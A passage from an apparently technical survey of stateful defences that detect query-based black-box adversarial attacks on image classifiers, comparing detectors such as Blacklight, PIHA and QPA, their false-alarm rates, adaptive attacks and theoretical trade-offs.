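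With the auto-encoder, an attacker can send about 138 queries before each alarm instead of 51, and the attack still succeeds in three cases out of four. It triggers 97 detections, the fewest of any attack with a success rate above 50 per cent.

The trained encoder helps more against some of these attackers than others. Against small brightness changes, a detector using plain pixel distances raised 263 alarms, almost the same number as the detector with the encoder. Against larger brightness changes, the pixel-distance detector raised only 60 alarms, compared with 481 with the encoder. Against the auto-encoder, it raised 12, compared with 97. The encoder had learned to ignore brightness changes, so it helped most when those changes greatly altered the pixel values.

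The attacks still succeeded after being detected. They continued after every alarm, as if the attacker had an unlimited supply of accounts, so the protection depends on how much an account costs. Chen and colleagues also considered an attacker who somehow knows when the next alarm is due and clears the account's history just beforehand by sending harmless queries. If each account's history holds 10,000 queries, the auto-encoder attack takes about 970,000 queries with this method. At the prices Google charged for image recognition, that would cost about $1,500 instead of $20.

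The defence costs the service little. Each encoded query takes up about half a kilobyte, so even 10.8 million of them, the most that one Google customer could send in 100 hours, would fill only 5.5 gigabytes. Chen and colleagues estimate that storage for such a customer would cost 14 cents a month.

Chen and colleagues also name attacks that the detector cannot stop. An attacker who doesn't care which image is misclassified can submit ordinary photographs until one is. With a classifier that is right 92 per cent of the time, this takes about 13 attempts. The detector also cannot stop a zero-query attack, because there are no earlier queries to compare. To counter this, they trained the classifier on adversarial examples prepared against other models. The success rate of one such attack fell from 73.8 to 14.4 per cent, but the classifier's error rate on ordinary images rose from 7.8 to 14.6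 per cent.

### Fingerprints from small windows

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) objected in *Blacklight* that an attacker with many accounts can continue an attack from another account when one is cancelled. They therefore wanted to detect as many of the attacking queries as possible and reject each one. The earlier detector flagged fewer than 2 per cent of the queries in an attack, because its design allows at most one alarm per 51 queries (1.96 per cent). They also considered its encoder too difficult to train for large images.

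Blacklight detects near-duplicate queries without a neural network. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, computes a cryptographic hash for each of many short windows of neighbouring values, and keeps a small selection of the hashes as the image's fingerprint. It raises an alarm if enough of these hashes also occur in the fingerprint of a single earlier query, from any account.

Cryptographic hashes work here because the rounding removes most small changes first. Suppose the detector rounds to the nearest multiple of 50, and a window contains the values 112, 104, 131, 98 and 88. They become 100, 100, 150, 100 and 100. If an attacker changes them to 114, 101, 129, 99 and 90, the rounded values stay the same, and so does the hash. A small change is likely to alter a rounded value only if the original value is close to a rounding boundary, as 126 is to 125.

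A change that remains after rounding affects only a few windows. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,053 windows of 20 consecutive values. Changing ten rounded values alters at most 200 of these windows, so at least 93 per cent of the hashes stay the same. If the fingerprint consists of, say, the 50 smallest hashes, most of it will also stay the same.

The hashes cannot feasibly be reversed, so even an attacker who knows the method has difficulty working out which small change would produce a different fingerprint. Hashes also make the search fast, because the detector can look each one up in a table and count how often the same earlier image turns up. The average time this takes does not depend on how many queries the table holds. Li and colleagues suggest emptying the table every day or two.

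They tested Blacklight against five attacks, on classifiers for datasets ranging from MNIST digits to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Two of the attacks used the classifier's probabilities, a setting that Chen and colleagues had not tested and expected to be harder to defend. Blacklight detected four of the attacks within the first two to six queries, and the Boundary Attack after fewer than 40 on average. It flagged more than 90 per cent of the queries in each of the other four attacks, but not in the Boundary Attack.

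None of the attacks succeeded when the service rejected every flagged query, whereas between 78 and 100 per cent succeeded against the earlier detector. This comparison assumes that accounts are free for the attacker, but Chen and colleagues had relied on each new account costing money.

A detector that reacts after a few queries should also be less vulnerable to shorter attacks. Li and colleagues tested this on Blacklight by simulating an attacker who learns from every query exactly how the classifier responds to small changes in the input, which no real attacker could learn from the answers alone. Blacklight detected all the simulated attacks based on the Carlini-Wagner method and 81 per cent of those based on projected gradient descent.

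These results cover the attacks known in 2020. In 2022, Li, Zhang, Yin and Liu introduced an attack designed to evade such detectors. A detector that catches most attackers who repeat a picture almost exactly may miss those who vary it, and a detector loose enough to catch both will flag more honest queries.

### Borrowed tools

Perceptual hashing is closely related to locality-sensitive hashing. Researchers in multimedia security use it to recognise a picture or a piece of music after compression or other processing. A simple perceptual hash divides an image into an 8 × 8 grid and records whether each cell is brighter on average than the whole image, which gives 64 bits. In a 512 × 512 image, each cell contains 4,096 pixels, so changing one pixel from black to white moves its cell's average by only 0.06 grey levels. The small changes made in a sensitivity attack therefore almost never alter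 the hash.

PIHA, a 2023 detector, uses perceptual image hashes to compare the queries sent to a neural network. AdvQDet, from 2024, returns to using an encoder, which it tunes for the task. Like the earlier detectors, both look for queries that resemble previous ones, and they differ mainly in how they measure the resemblance.

PIHA uses perceptual hashing, a tool from multimedia security, but this does not show that the defence came from watermarking. Perceptual hashing is widely known as a way to find copies, so someone could use it to find similar queries without having heard of oracle attacks. Borrowing the defence from watermarking would mean adopting the idea of storing hashes of earlier queries and reacting when a variant appears.

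Venturini took the hash function from theoretical computer science and mentioned perceptual hashing as another example of a hash that tolerates small changes. The combination of such a hash with a query history was therefore in print at least 14 years before Chen and colleagues' detector.

In 2018 Quiring and colleagues listed locality-sensitive hashing among the watermarking defences that machine-learning researchers could adopt. The similarity-based detector of Chen and colleagues appeared the following year, but nothing suggests that the list inspired it. They describe their scheme as the first, to their knowledge, to use the query history to detect attacks that create adversarial examples. They name PRADA as the closest earlier work and do not mention watermarking when discussing related research. Their encoder follows computer-vision work on visual similarity, and they trace the idea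 of altering each query to blind signatures in cryptography and to mimicry attacks.

Their claim to be first is correct as worded. Venturini protected a watermark, and the boundary count for decision trees defended against model extraction. Li and colleagues knew of only one earlier defence against query attacks on neural networks, Chen and colleagues' detector.

Machine-learning researchers most likely reinvented the similarity test. The works that the ACM's digital library lists as citing Venturini's 2004 paper date mostly from 2005 to 2010, and none of them is a defence for a neural network. Anyone who looks at the queries of such an attack in order will notice how alike they are, so two fields could easily have reached the same idea separately.

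Venturini provided no experiments, but watermarking researchers could now use the later ones. The attacks that Blacklight detected within six queries included HopSkipJump, a close relative of the Blind Newton attack. A hash table should therefore also detect the Blind Newton attack early, at least if the attacker does not try to vary the queries. The sensitivity attack should be even easier to recognise, because changing a single pixel barely changes the direction of the image vector. In the 512 × 512 example, even changing one pixel by 255 grey levels would alter a 64-bit hash only about one time in five, and then usually by a single bit.

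## Using the order and direction of queries

A similarity test compares each new query with earlier ones one at a time, so it can miss an attacker who keeps every pair of queries just different enough to pass. In 2023 Feng and colleagues published such an attack, OARS (Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling), which uses the service's rejections to learn how different two queries must be and then runs an ordinary query attack within that limit. Several newer detectors therefore examine whole sequences of queries.

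### A family tree of queries

*Query Provenance Analysis* describes a detector, QPA, that links each new query to the most similar earlier one, its "parent", so that the queries in a search form a tree. If no earlier query is similar enough, the new query starts a new tree. On colour images, QPA measures similarity as PIHA does, by the share of hash values that two images have in common.

HopSkipJump and similar attacks produce a distinctive tree of queries. Each round of small changes to one image forms a cluster, and the step to a new image links that cluster to the next. Benign queries are mostly unrelated, and in one comparison 84 per cent had no links.

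QPA scores each tree by adding up the similarities along its links, which exposes a long search even if no two of its queries are suspiciously alike. If an attacker sends 200 queries and keeps the similarity along each link down to 0.3, the 199 links add up to about 60. Two nearly identical holiday photographs with a similarity of 0.95 have a higher average but a total of only 0.95.

To find unusually high totals, QPA applies Grubbs's test, a standard test for outliers, which calculates

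G = (Y_max − Ȳ) / s

where Y_max is the highest total, Ȳ the average and s the standard deviation. If G is too large, the detector sets that tree aside as suspicious and tests the rest again. The test assumes normally distributed values, which is unrealistic when most queries have no relatives, so its nominal significance level of 1 per cent says little about false alarms.

A graph neural network then classifies the suspicious trees using their shape and the strength of their links. It processes only trees of about 15 queries or more, and its training data included five sequences from each attack. In an experiment with HopSkipJump, removing this second stage raised the false-positive rate, here the share of honest queries flagged, from about zero to 5.29 per cent.

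Cover queries should be much less effective against QPA than against a boundary count, because an unrelated photograph does not join the attacker's tree and so cannot lower the tree's total. In the main tests, 99 of every 100 queries were benign.

### What the tree adds to pairwise comparison

The tests covered six attacks and four image collections. The table shows the share of attacking queries that each defence detected.

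| Attack and dataset | Blacklight | PIHA | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, ImageNet | 3% | 35% | 99% |
| SurFree, ImageNet | 5% | 6% | 99% |
| HopSkipJump, ImageNet | 95% | 95% | 98% |
| HopSkipJump, CIFAR-10 | 95% | 97% | 89% |
| QEBA, CIFAR-10 | 95% | 97% | 76% |
| Average of all tests | 71% | 77% | 96% |

Most of QPA's improvement is against the Boundary Attack and SurFree, whose queries often differ too much for a pairwise test. On CIFAR-10, QPA did worse than both older detectors against HopSkipJump and QEBA, another label-only attack. QPA flagged 0.04 per cent of honest queries on average, compared with 0.77 per cent for Blacklight and 0.17 per cent for PIHA. Blacklight's average is high mainly because it flagged 13 per cent in one test, the Boundary Attack on MNIST.

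QPA's advantage was larger against OARS attacks, which succeeded on average 77.63 per cent of the time against Blacklight and 87.72 per cent against PIHA, but only 4.08 per cent against QPA. In one example, an OARS version of NES evaded both older detectors after about 3,000 queries. Against QPA, it stopped after 614 because it found no direction in which to continue. Every pairwise similarity in that run stayed below the usual alarm threshold, so QPA detected the attack from the sequence as a whole.

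QPA raises its first alarm after about 20 queries on average, whereas the older detectors raise theirs after about five, so its protection against very short attacks is limited. On CIFAR-10, the OARS version of the Square Attack, which recolours random squares, succeeded 20 per cent of the time, and the OARS version of QEBA succeeded 18 per cent of the time. Some of these attacks found an adversarial example within ten queries, before QPA had a tree large enough to classify.

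### Scores that depend on earlier scores

Lee, Fang and Chang were more concerned with false alarms on similar pictures, such as frames from a surveillance camera. Their detector, published in June 2026, groups similar queries, then checks whether the classifier's scores for them are correlated over time. An attacker chooses queries according to earlier answers, so the scores should drift. Lee, Fang and Chang expect the scores of ordinary video frames to vary independently.

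Like Blacklight, the first phase rounds pixel values coarsely and compares small windows of them. This comparison only approximates how similar two pictures are, and Lee, Fang and Chang evaded Blacklight with changes that altered the windows but left the pictures much alike. They therefore made their detector's rounding less predictable by adding a secret random number, the salt, to the pixel values and occasionally rounding a value up instead of down.

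With the settings used for CIFAR-10, a pixel value of 120 normally falls to 80 but has a 2.5 per cent chance of rising to 160. About 60 per cent of windows with 20 such values contain none that rise. Similar images can therefore still share windows, but an attacker cannot predict which ones.

The first phase can afford loose thresholds because the second removes false alarms. On ImageNet, a query joins a group if only seven of its 75 sampled windows match earlier ones. Once a group contains 15 queries, the detector takes the class that the classifier assigned to the first query and lists the probability of that class for every query in the group. It then applies the Ljung-Box test, whose statistic is

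Q = n(n + 2) Σ rₖ² / (n − k), summed over k from 1 to h

Here n is the number of queries, rₖ is the correlation between the list and a copy of itself shifted by k places, and h is the largest shift considered. The test converts Q into a p-value, the probability of a Q at least this large if the scores are independent. The detector raises an alarm if p is below 0.025.

If the probability falls by 0.02 at each of 15 queries, the correlation at a shift of one place is 0.8. When the test uses only this shift, Q is 11.7 and p is about 0.0006, well below the alarm threshold. A correlation of 0.5 would not quite trigger the alarm.

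Lee, Fang and Chang used sequences of 15 queries to choose the threshold. This threshold flagged every sequence from the Square Attack and 2 per cent of the sequences of randomly chosen photographs, close to the 2.5 per cent that the theory predicts for independent scores.

### Camera stills and shuffled traffic

The main experiment used five attacks: the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump, a version of HopSkipJump designed to evade Blacklight, the Square Attack and SimBA. It hid the first 50 queries of an attack, in their original order, among 5,000 ordinary photographs and 2,000 stills from two video collections. The table gives averages over the five attacks.

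| Dataset and rate | New detector | Blacklight, default settings | Blacklight, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, true-positive rate | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10, false-positive rate | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet, true-positive rate | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| ImageNet, false-positive rate | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.00 |

The true-positive rate is the share of attacking queries detected, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest queries flagged. (The paper also describes both as shares of the flagged queries, but then they would have to add up to one, and they do not.) Lee, Fang and Chang summarise the results as a true-positive rate of 1.00 against 0.97 and a false-positive rate of at most 0.06 against 0.42. The first comparison comes from CIFAR-10 and the second from ImageNet. The 0.06 is an average, and the rate for the Boundary Attack on ImageNet was 0.09.

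Camera stills made up 29 per cent of the honest traffic and most of Blacklight's false positives. A service that receives few stills would see a much smaller difference between the two detectors.

The experiment also shuffled the stills, which removed any gradual change between frames that might cause the second phase to flag honest queries as an attack. A further experiment was more realistic in this respect because it used successive stills. For each dataset, it compared 100 attacking sequences of 50 queries with 300 honest ones, divided equally between random photographs, noisy copies of one image and successive stills. The new detector flagged every attacking sequence and no honest one. Blacklight flagged 66 per cent of the honest sequences on CIFAR-10 and 63 per cent on ImageNet.

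Even so, with none of the 100 sequences of stills flagged, the true rate of false positives on such sequences could still be as high as about 3 per cent. The noisy copies were an easy case, because the noise in each copy was independent of the noise in the others. Harder cases would include frames from a car approaching a road sign, like those PRADA had difficulty with. The classifier's confidence in the sign would probably rise from frame to frame, so the scores would be strongly correlated even without an attacker.

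The detector needed about 20 queries to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. A true-positive rate of 1.00 must therefore include queries that the service had already answered. The tests covered only the first 50 queries, and correlation may be weaker later in an attack. For example, when HopSkipJump tries random changes around one image, no query depends on the answer to another, so the scores may vary almost independently.

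Lee, Fang and Chang tested OARS only against the first phase. It never succeeded within 50,000 queries, but on CIFAR-10 it also failed every time against Blacklight. In the QPA experiments, OARS versions of the same two attacks had beaten Blacklight on that dataset, HopSkipJump in 82 per cent of attempts and the Boundary Attack in 98 per cent. The CIFAR-10 result is therefore weak evidence for the new detector. The ImageNet result is more informative, because OARS did succeed against Blacklight there, in 35 per cent of attempts with HopSkipJump and 55 per cent with the Boundary Attack.

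### The angle between two moves

Park and colleagues instead look at the direction in which queries change. For three successive queries x₁, x₂ and x₃, their detector calculates what they call Delta Similarity, the cosine of the angle between the moves x₂ − x₁ and x₃ − x₂. In a bisection, both moves lie on one line, so the cosine is 1 if the search continues in the same direction and −1 if it turns back.

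Other parts of an attack also produce characteristic cosines between successive moves. HopSkipJump estimates a direction by adding random changes u₁, u₂ and u₃ to the same image. The image cancels when the detector subtracts one query from the next, leaving the moves u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂. As Park and colleagues explain, random vectors with many dimensions are almost exactly at right angles and almost equal in length. If that length is 1, the dot product of the two moves is about −1 and each move has a length of about √2, so the cosine is about −0.5. NES tries each change in both directions, x + u and then x − u, and the same calculation gives about −0.71.

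The detector collects the last 256 cosines in a histogram, which a small neural network classifies as honest traffic or one of six known attacks. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the detector recognised at least 99.42 per cent of the attack traffic sampled at random points. On CIFAR-10, it also detected QEBA and SurFree every time, although neither attack was in its training data. It detected 99.98 per cent of the Boundary Attack's queries on CIFAR-10, compared with 38.08 per cent for PIHA and 23.96 per cent for Blacklight.

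OARS also did badly against it, succeeding in none of the tests with NES, HopSkipJump or QEBA and in 5 per cent of those with the Square Attack. Changing the size of the random steps does not help the attacker much, because the angles between them stay the same.

The false-positive rate, the share of honest images that triggered an alarm, was at most 0.03 per cent on three ordinary image collections, zero for pictures from a moving car and 1.29 per cent for aerial infrared pictures. For nearly identical film frames it rose to 17.99 per cent, compared with 25.47 per cent for Blacklight and 26.19 per cent for PIHA. QPA may raise fewer false alarms on video. It flagged 0.23 per cent of frames from 100 videos of faces, although the two experiments used different footage.

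One possible reason for such false alarms is geometric. If a fixed camera films a motionless scene, successive frames differ only by random sensor noise, so their cosines would be close to −0.5, as in HopSkipJump. The noisy copies in Lee, Fang and Chang's experiment imitate this situation, and their detector flagged none of them. The classifier's scores may therefore provide information that the angles do not.

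Each cosine uses three successive queries, so cover queries (unrelated pictures inserted between the attacking ones) quickly disrupt the pattern. The detector caught every attack with up to 1.5 cover queries per attacking query, about 80 per cent with two, and almost none with ten. Park and colleagues therefore added a filter that reduces each picture to a small outline and passes on only pictures whose outlines resemble one of the previous 100. With this filter, the detector caught more than 99 per cent of attacks even with ten cover queries per attacking query. However, the filter still passes on the kind of similar pictures that caused most of the original detector's false alarms.

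The low attack success rates against QPA and the angle detector depend on how distortion is measured. Most of the original tests did not limit the largest change to any pixel value. When Ali, Azad and colleagues did so in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, attacks succeeded at least 32.5 per cent of the time against QPA and 63.8 per cent against the angle detector.

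### Error bounds and measured traffic

The angle detector and the watermarking line-search test both respond to three queries on one line. The angle detector checks only successive triples, so it examines 256 triples in 258 queries. The line-search test can respond to an aligned triple among all of the about 2.8 million in those queries, even if cover queries separate its members. The angle detector lacks this advantage, but it recognises attacks that seldom or never search along a line.

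Tondi and colleagues model honest traffic as images with independent components of equal variance. Three unrelated images from this model give a cosine of about −0.5, for the same reason that HopSkipJump's random changes do. The angle detector therefore could not distinguish this traffic from those changes, although the line-search test is almost perfect under the same model.

Real photographs vary more in contrast. For three unrelated images with standard deviations of 20, 60 and 20 grey levels, the expected cosine is about −0.9, while for 60, 20 and 60 it is about −0.1. Honest traffic therefore produces a broad range of angles, which makes HopSkipJump's narrow peak stand out. This variation in contrast helps the angle detector, although it hindered the line-search test on blocks of real photographs.

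The newer detectors have no guarantees comparable to the error bounds that Tondi and colleagues derived for the line-search test. QPA and the angle detector depend on trained classifiers, so their error rates come from measurements on particular attacks and image collections. Lee, Fang and Chang prove a bound, but only on how closely a few sampled windows approximate the similarity of two images. The p-value in their second phase gives a false-positive rate for independent scores, but not the probability of missing an attack.

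Tondi and colleagues' bounds are of limited use to someone running an image classifier, because the error rates on real photographs were far higher than the bounds. The measured rates are more relevant if the service's traffic resembles the test traffic. A defender could calculate how the line-search test's error rates should change with image size or noise, but would have to measure the newer detectors' rates again.

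None of the three papers draws a connection to watermarking. *Query Provenance Analysis* takes its main idea from intrusion detection, where analysts trace how files and processes on a computer gave rise to one another. Lee, Fang and Chang borrow their test from time-series statistics. Park and colleagues start from how attacks estimate a direction, and their account of earlier defences begins with Chen and colleagues' 2019 detector.

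## Honest traffic, false alarms and undetectable attacks

Tondi and colleagues could derive error bounds for watermark metadetectors because they assumed that honest queries are independent, that the defender knows their statistics, and that the designer has placed the boundary far from typical images. A classifier's owner can't rely on any of these assumptions, and also faces attackers who prepare an adversarial example elsewhere and submit only the finished image.

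### Honest traffic at a classifier

Quiring and colleagues note that a watermark's pattern determines the detector's boundary, whereas a classifier learns its boundary from training data. This difference greatly affects error rates. In the invented 512 × 512 example, about one honest image in 6.5 million falls on the wrong side of the threshold, while the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier of Chen and colleagues mislabels about one ordinary photograph in 13. Some of these mislabelled photographs may lie far from any boundary, because a classifier can be wrong with high confidence, but many honest photographs probably lie close to one. A watermark's designer could use a stronger pattern to widen the gap between honest images and the boundary, but a classifier's owner cannot change the photographs that customers submit.

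The owner also has to estimate the statistics of honest traffic from a sample. QPA, the detector in *Query Provenance Analysis*, first measures how similar about 1,000 honest queries are to one another. It then links a new query to an earlier one only if the two are more similar than 90 per cent of the pairs in that sample. Without this threshold, honest queries join the attackers' trees. In an experiment with HopSkipJump, removing the threshold raised the false-positive rate (the share of honest queries flagged) from about zero to 1.31 per cent on three image collections, and detection failed completely on ImageNet. The sample therefore has to be representative, and the threshold may be wrong for a customer who starts submitting a new kind of picture.

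Independence fails most clearly with video. *Query Provenance Analysis* reports false-positive rates on frames from 100 randomly chosen face videos and, separately, on CelebA-HQ, a collection of portraits. The table gives the portrait rate as an average over six attack experiments.

| Detector | Separate portraits | Video frames |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | 0.07% | 31.68% |
| PIHA | 0.06% | 23.66% |
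| QPA | 0.00% | 0.23% |

Both columns cover images of faces, but Blacklight's rate is about 450 times as high for video frames as for portraits, so tests on portraits alone would not have revealed the higher rate.

Exact copies of a picture need not cause false alarms. The classifier gives the same answer each time, so an attacker learns nothing new and the service can ignore the match. But people often crop or recompress a popular picture before submitting it, and a similarity test is designed to detect such altered copies.

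### The trade-off in a similarity test

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, describe these defences in a common form with four parts:

- The classifier f labels the inputs.
- The feature extractor H turns each input into features, with some measure of the distance between them.
- The query store holds earlier queries.
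- The threshold τ determines how close two queries must be to raise an alarm.

The defence flags a query x if

‖H(x) − H(x_h)‖ ≤ τ

for any stored query x_h. In Blacklight, H produces a set of 50 hashes, and the distance is the number of hashes that two images do not share. PIHA blurs the image, keeps only its hue, adds up the values in blocks of 7 × 7 pixels and records how each block compares with its neighbours.

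Raising the threshold τ can only add matches, so it never reduces detections or false alarms. Suppose four attacking queries are at distances of 1, 3, 6 and 8 from their nearest stored queries, and four honest ones are at 5, 9, 14 and 20. With τ = 4, the defence catches two attacking queries and flags no honest ones. With τ = 8, it catches all four but also flags one honest query. The trade-off arises because the two groups' distances overlap. If every attacking query were closer to its nearest stored query than every honest one, some threshold would separate them perfectly.

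In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang tested Blacklight and found a large overlap between honest and attacking sequences. With its default settings on CIFAR-10, Blacklight caught every attacking sequence but also flagged two-thirds of the honest ones. After they tuned it for overall accuracy, it flagged none of the honest sequences but caught only 53 of the 100 attacks.

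### A limit on detection

Hooda and colleagues begin with a simple model in which H rounds every value to the nearest whole number, and the defence flags a query only if its rounded values all match those of an earlier one. Each honest image comes from its own cluster, centred on whole numbers. The attacker takes such an image and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation β to each value. If α_det is the share of these noisy queries that the defence detects and α_fp is the false-positive rate, then

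α_det ≤ 1 − q(1 − α_fp)

where q is the probability that the noise changes the rounded values of an image at the exact centre of its cluster. For an image with a single value and β = 0.5, q is about 0.32. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the defence can then detect at most 69 per cent of the attacking queries.

With ten values, changing any one of them avoids a match, so q rises to 0.98 and the limit falls to about 3 per cent. The published formula instead uses the probability that all ten values change, which gives a limit above 99.99 per cent. That limit is valid, but so high that it rules out almost nothing.

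The main theorem covers other feature extractors, as long as distances between features stay roughly in proportion to distances between images. For any two images x₁ and x₂, the extractor must satisfy

K_L ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖H(x₁) − H(x₂)‖ ≤ K_U ‖x₁ − x₂‖

with fixed constants K_L and K_U. Let M be the average distance between two honest images, and let δ be the attacker's noise. The theorem is then equivalent to

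α_det ≤ P(‖δ‖ ≤ R), where R = (K_U / K_L) × M / (1 − α_fp)

The proof takes two steps. The defence can detect a noisy copy only if the noise is no longer than τ/K_L. It also flags every pair of honest images closer than τ/K_U, so τ cannot be very large unless the false-positive rate is high. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can be far above its average, makes this limit precise: τ ≤ K_U M / (1 − α_fp). Substituting the largest permitted τ into τ/K_L gives R.

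In an invented example with CIFAR-10-sized images, the 3,072 values vary independently with a standard deviation of 50 grey levels, so two honest images are about 3,900 apart. The length of the noise is almost exactly β × √3,072, so even with K_U = K_L the limit permits nearly complete detection until β reaches about 71 grey levels, at which point the noise is stronger than the picture. The false-positive rate hardly affects the result, because lowering it from 1 to 0.1 per cent reduces R by less than 1 per cent.

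The theorem therefore gives an upper limit on detection, often a very loose one, and doesn't guarantee that a real defence comes near it. It also requires K_L to be greater than zero, so no two different images can have the same features. Practical extractors violate this condition. Chen and colleagues' encoder, for example, reduces 3,072 freely varying values to 256 numbers, and no continuous function can do that without giving some different images the same features. Extractors that ignore brightness or small shifts are designed to do this.

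### Noise, detection and the attacker's progress

Hooda and colleagues showed the trade-off more directly by testing Blacklight and PIHA on ImageNet and on TinyImages, the collection of 32 × 32 pictures from which CIFAR-10 comes. They calculated false-positive rates on one million images, except for PIHA on ImageNet, where they used 100,000 and extrapolated. To measure detection, they added noise of various strengths to 100 images.

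In every setting, a threshold that detected more noisy copies also flagged more honest images. With stronger noise, the defender had to accept more false alarms for the same detection rate. On ImageNet, both detectors did badly once β exceeded 0.01, which is about 2.5 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. So the trade-off becomes a practical problem at noise levels far below those at which the theorem would limit detection in the invented example.

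Hooda and colleagues also tested whether a larger ratio K_U/K_L allows better detection, as they expected from the theorem. Neither extractor is continuous, so they estimated the ratio from 10,000 pairs of original and noisy images. PIHA appeared to have the larger ratio and detected more attacks on ImageNet. This is weak evidence for their expectation, because a larger ratio only loosens an upper limit, and two detectors can differ for many other reasons.

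Stronger noise also makes each step of an attack less effective. Many attacks estimate the gradient, the direction in which the classifier's error grows fastest, by comparing the classifier's answers for nearby inputs. Widely scattered inputs give a less accurate estimate of the gradient at one point. In the experiments, stronger noise made the attacker harder to detect, but each step along the estimated direction increased the error less.

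Hooda and colleagues offer a further theorem to explain this, but it cannot be correct for very small β. As β approaches zero, the estimate in their formula shrinks towards zero, yet the theorem implies that it is almost certainly about as long as the true gradient. The argument about the attacker's burden therefore depends on the measurements.

### A thousand false alarms in a million queries

A low false-positive rate can still produce many false alarms. At the 0.1 per cent rate that Chen and colleagues chose, a million honest queries produce 1,000 false alarms on average. How many customers this affects depends on how the queries and alarms are distributed among them.

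If an account sends n independent queries, each with a false-alarm probability p, the probability of at least one alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 1,000 queries at 0.1 per cent, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The table shows three ways the same million queries could produce about 1,000 alarms.

| Honest traffic | Accounts flagged | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 accounts with 100 independent queries each | about 950 | 9.5% |
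| 1,000 accounts with 1,000 independent queries each | about 630 | 63% |
| 1,000 accounts with 1,000 queries each, where one account with a fixed camera causes every alarm | 1 | 0.1% |

Converting a per-query false-alarm rate into a per-user rate requires the number of queries per account and some knowledge of how alarms cluster. To flag no more than 1 per cent of honest accounts that send 1,000 independent queries each, a service needs a per-query rate of about one in 100,000. Chen and colleagues point out that some earlier detectors of adversarial examples used a rate of about 5 per cent. At that rate, an honest account that sends 100 independent queries would have a 99.4 per cent chance of triggering at least one alarm.

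Small false-alarm rates per query add up quickly over a sequence. When Lee, Fang and Chang tested Blacklight on 100 sequences of 50 unrelated ImageNet photographs, it flagged 18 of the sequences. If one alarm is enough to flag a sequence and alarms are independent, a rate of only 0.4 per cent per query would produce this result.

For video, the share of frames flagged does not determine the share of clips affected, so an estimate of one from the other could be far too high or far too low. QPA flagged 0.23 per cent of the frames in the videos of faces. If alarms were independent, a ten-second clip of 250 frames would have a 44 per cent chance of at least one. But QPA evaluates whole trees of linked queries, so its alarms may be concentrated in a few clips. If all clips were the same length and QPA flagged either every frame of a clip or none, only 0.23 per cent of clips would be affected.

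Hooda and colleagues' main theorem uses yet another false-positive rate, which concerns a single pair of honest images. But a detector compares each query with everything in its store. If two unrelated images have a one-in-a-million chance of matching, and the comparisons are independent, a query compared with a million stored images has a 63 per cent chance of at least one match.

Detections accumulate too. Suppose a detector flags only 10 per cent of attacking queries and 0.1 per cent of honest ones. After 50 independent queries, an attacker has a 99.5 per cent chance of having triggered at least one alarm, compared with 5 per cent for an honest user. A service could use this difference by waiting for several alarms before acting. If it waited for the fifth, its chance of acting against an honest account with 1,000 independent queries would fall from 63 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. Waiting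 would not help the customer with the fixed camera, whose alarms come in bursts.

Attackers are also rare, so most alarms may be false even when the detector is good. In QPA's main tests, one query in 100 belonged to an attack, and QPA detected 96 per cent of attacking queries and flagged 0.04 per cent of honest ones. At these rates, about 96 per cent of flagged queries come from attackers. If only one query in 10,000 belonged to an attack, a million queries would include 100 attacking ones. QPA would catch 96 of them and flag about 400 honest queries, so about four in five flagged queries would be honest.

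### Attackers who adapt

Adaptive attacks published in 2023 greatly weakened the similarity-based defences of the time. *Query Provenance Analysis* argues that a stricter threshold is an impractical remedy because it would flag more honest queries and still not stop the stronger attacks. The newer detectors, which examine whole sequences of queries, resisted these attacks better in their designers' tests.

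QPA also did well against a simpler disguise, in which the attacker slightly rotates, shifts or rescales each query. Such attacks succeeded about 8 per cent of the time on average against Blacklight and PIHA, and 0.3 per cent against QPA. On the portraits, though, the disguised Boundary Attack succeeded 96 per cent of the time against Blacklight and 54 per cent against PIHA, but never against QPA.

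### Attacks with no history

In a zero-query attack, the attacker trains a substitute model for the same task, prepares an adversarial example against it and submits only the finished image to the target. This often works because different models tend to make the same mistakes, even when trained on different data. The attacker sends the target no earlier queries, so a better similarity measure or a longer history would not help the defender.

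A watermark with a secret random pattern is much less exposed than a classifier to attacks prepared on a substitute detector, because independently drawn patterns are almost unrelated, while classifiers for the same task learn similar boundaries. An attacker can still damage the watermark with heavy processing, without sending a query, but cannot use a detector with a different pattern to prepare a precise removal.

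Chen and colleagues reply that a service should combine their detector with a defence against zero-query attacks. They tested it with ensemble adversarial training, in which the classifier also learns from adversarial examples made against other models. They generated the test examples using a separate model that they had left out of this training. To favour the attacker, they trained that model on the same photographs as the target.

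| Zero-query attack | Success against ordinary classifier | Success after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method, any wrong label | 73.8% | 14.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, any wrong label | 59.1% | 16.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, chosen wrong label | 18.8% | 1.0% |

The fast gradient sign method changes all pixels in a single step, while the Carlini-Wagner method searches for a suitable change over many steps. After the training, the success rate of the fast gradient sign method was no higher than the classifier's error rate on unaltered photographs.

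The stateful detector was still needed after the training, and in this experiment each defence covered a weakness of the other. The Boundary Attack still succeeded against the retrained classifier in 95 per cent of attempts, but raised an average of 391 alarms. The best success rate for NES fell from 76 per cent against the ordinary classifier to 17 per cent against the retrained one, with 442 alarms. An attack that used the target's answers to train a substitute succeeded in 5 per cent of attempts instead of 14, and raised 82 alarms, as before.

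Even when nobody is attacking, the retrained classifier in the combination makes almost twice as many mistakes. Suppose a service counts all mistakes equally and receives only honest photographs and examples from the fast gradient sign method. The training then reduces the total number of mistakes only if more than about 10 per cent of the images are attacks. If one image in 1,000 were an attack, the training would be worthwhile only if the service considered a successful attack more than 100 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake.

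## Where the history is kept and what follows an alarm

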